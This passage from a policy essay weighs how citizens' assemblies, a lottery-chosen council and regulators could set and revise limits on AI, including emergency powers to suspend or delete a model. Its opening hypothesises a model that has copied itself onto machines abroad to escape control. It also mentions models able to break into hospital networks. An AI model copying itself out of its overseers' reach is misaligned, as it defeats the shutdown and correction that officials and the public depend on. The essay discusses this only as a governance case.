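Limits set in advance can fail because nobody can foresee every emergency. Fourteen days might be too short if the model has already copied itself onto machines abroad, and obeying the limit could then do more harm than breaking it. Officials should have some way to exceed the limit, such as getting a judge's permission within hours. The assembly could also set different limits for different actions. Officials should need much stronger evidence to order a model deleted than to switch off a company's service, because deletion is harder to reverse.

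Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type first and investigate afterwards because the law gives them the power, airlines know about it, and investigators separate from the airline look into the cause. An assembly would add little to that decision. With AI, however, officials might be cutting off a tool that millions of people use to work and to talk to each other, so there is more reason to ask those people in advance how far the power should go.

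The review stage of Xiyue's scheme most needs protection from hindsight. If the suspended model turns out to have been harmless, assembly members will be tempted to blame the official, even though the warning signs on the Friday may have been alarming. They would need a record of what she knew at the time, which only investigators can put together. Public inquiries already do this, usually under a judge. An assembly could use the investigators' findings to decide whether the official stayed within the limits the public had agreed to. It should have new members, since the people who drew up the limits have an interest in showing that those limits worked.

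### Rules that depend on future evidence

An assembly can say what should happen if next year's models do certain things, even if it can't know whether they will. For example, it could recommend that audits become compulsory once independent tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks.

Such a rule has to say who decides whether the condition is met, and what happens if it can't be measured reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that the capabilities they study are also becoming harder to measure. If the duties apply only after a clear result, and no clear result is possible, they will never apply. An assembly could prevent this by making the duties apply whenever two independent evaluators report that they cannot tell whether the condition is met.

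It should also record the rule's purpose next to the number. Faisal reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizons of new models would grow from 16 hours to about 133 in the eleven months an average assembly takes. The 16-hour rule might then cover most new models, and companies would ask the regulator to raise the threshold as outdated. If members wrote that they chose 16 hours because a model with that horizon could attack a hospital, the regulator should refuse, since better models do not make hospitals safer. But if hospitals had meanwhile repaired their networks, a higher threshold might be reasonable.

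This is close to how agencies already update technical standards under a law that fixes their aim. They do it better than an assembly could, because they have permanent staff. But over several small revisions that each look technical, an agency could move away from what the public wanted. Requiring agencies to put large changes to a new citizens' jury would catch some of that, and a four-day jury is short enough to be practical.

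### A council that can meet again

Frazier's proposal keeps the same citizens available for longer. A council of 100 Americans, chosen by lottery, would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of drafts submitted by developers, research groups and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models trained on each draft. Developers could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose access to federal contracts.

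The most useful feature here, which an ordinary assembly lacks, is that CAISI could recall the council. The three constitutions would stay in place for two years, but if models changed so much that one constitution became inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. On the trend Faisal reports, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold over a two-year term, so the council would probably need to meet again more than once.

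However, CAISI would have a good deal of power in this scheme, because it would do much of the work of compiling and checking the briefing, assessing the drafts and recommending when to reopen the question. If its leaders wanted to avoid controversy for two years, the council might never meet again. A simple fix would be to let a third of the members demand a meeting.

A worse problem with the briefing is that members would learn about AI constitutions partly from companies that want the council to choose their drafts. Frazier expects experts in government and industry to compile the briefing, and developers would also submit drafts to the council. Outside critics should have the right to add a reply to each part of the material, and members should know who wrote what.

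Longer terms also weaken a lottery's protection against lobbying, because a company would have two years to get to know 100 named councillors. Fewer people could accept a place. The nurse could perhaps arrange 19 days away from the ward, but she might be unable to take on a three-month briefing followed by two years of duties unless her employer had to keep her job open.

The council would deal with how models behave, not how dangerous they may become. Frazier's advice to legislators is more relevant to danger thresholds. He wants them to regulate outcomes rather than features of today's models, such as the number of parameters, because the significance of those features will soon change. The FRONTIER Act's limit of 10²⁶ computing operations is the kind of rule he warns against. A time horizon is closer to an outcome than a count of operations is, but the nurse cares about whether her hospital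 can be broken into.

The council would know less than an expert agency and learn more slowly. But unlike CAISI's officials, its members would not answer to a president who may want a particular kind of chatbot. That independence is a reason to let them choose between constitutions. It doesn't make them better at telling when a constitution has stopped working, so it makes sense for CAISI to monitor that, as long as the agency cannot also stop the council from meeting.

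### Starting fast and finishing slowly

Landemore fears that there may be no time for a good process, and proposes to start with a quick one that slower ones can correct. It has three tiers:

1. **A consultation through chatbots.** AI companies would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months.
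2. **An online deliberation.** People around the world would discuss the draft with each other, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

There is at least a draft if events move faster than expected, and the better-informed tiers take over if they move more slowly. The consultation questions are also the right kind, because they are about what people want from AI, which changes more slowly than what AI can do.

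Landemore admits that a draft based on a huge but possibly unrepresentative group would have only limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed. The models also tended to narrow the range of moral views. If they summarised what humanity wants, they might shift the answers of people in Lagos towards Californian opinion. Landemore suggests reporting results by region and having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control all the models.

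Briefing the public is another difficulty. Someone who is asked what AI should never do may well ask the chatbot how dangerous AI is. She would then be relying solely on the company that built the chatbot for an answer about its own product. Independent experts who disagree with each other should write that answer, and every chatbot should give it.

The quick draft may also be hard to replace. Landemore hopes the slower tiers will take over before it becomes fixed, but by then companies may have trained models on it and governments may have quoted it in laws. People who join the later assemblies would have less influence because they would be amending a text rather than writing one. An expiry date would help. If the draft lapsed after eighteen months unless an assembly had confirmed it, its supporters would have a reason to make sure the assembly met.

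Agencies have the same trouble with interim guidance, which they issue quickly and sometimes leave in force for years because replacing it takes work. They are still much better than a global consultation at answering urgent questions, such as whether a model released this morning can break into a hospital's computer systems. Agencies could use the consultation to learn what people most want to prevent, but it would be a mistake to ask hundreds of millions of people to interpret test results.
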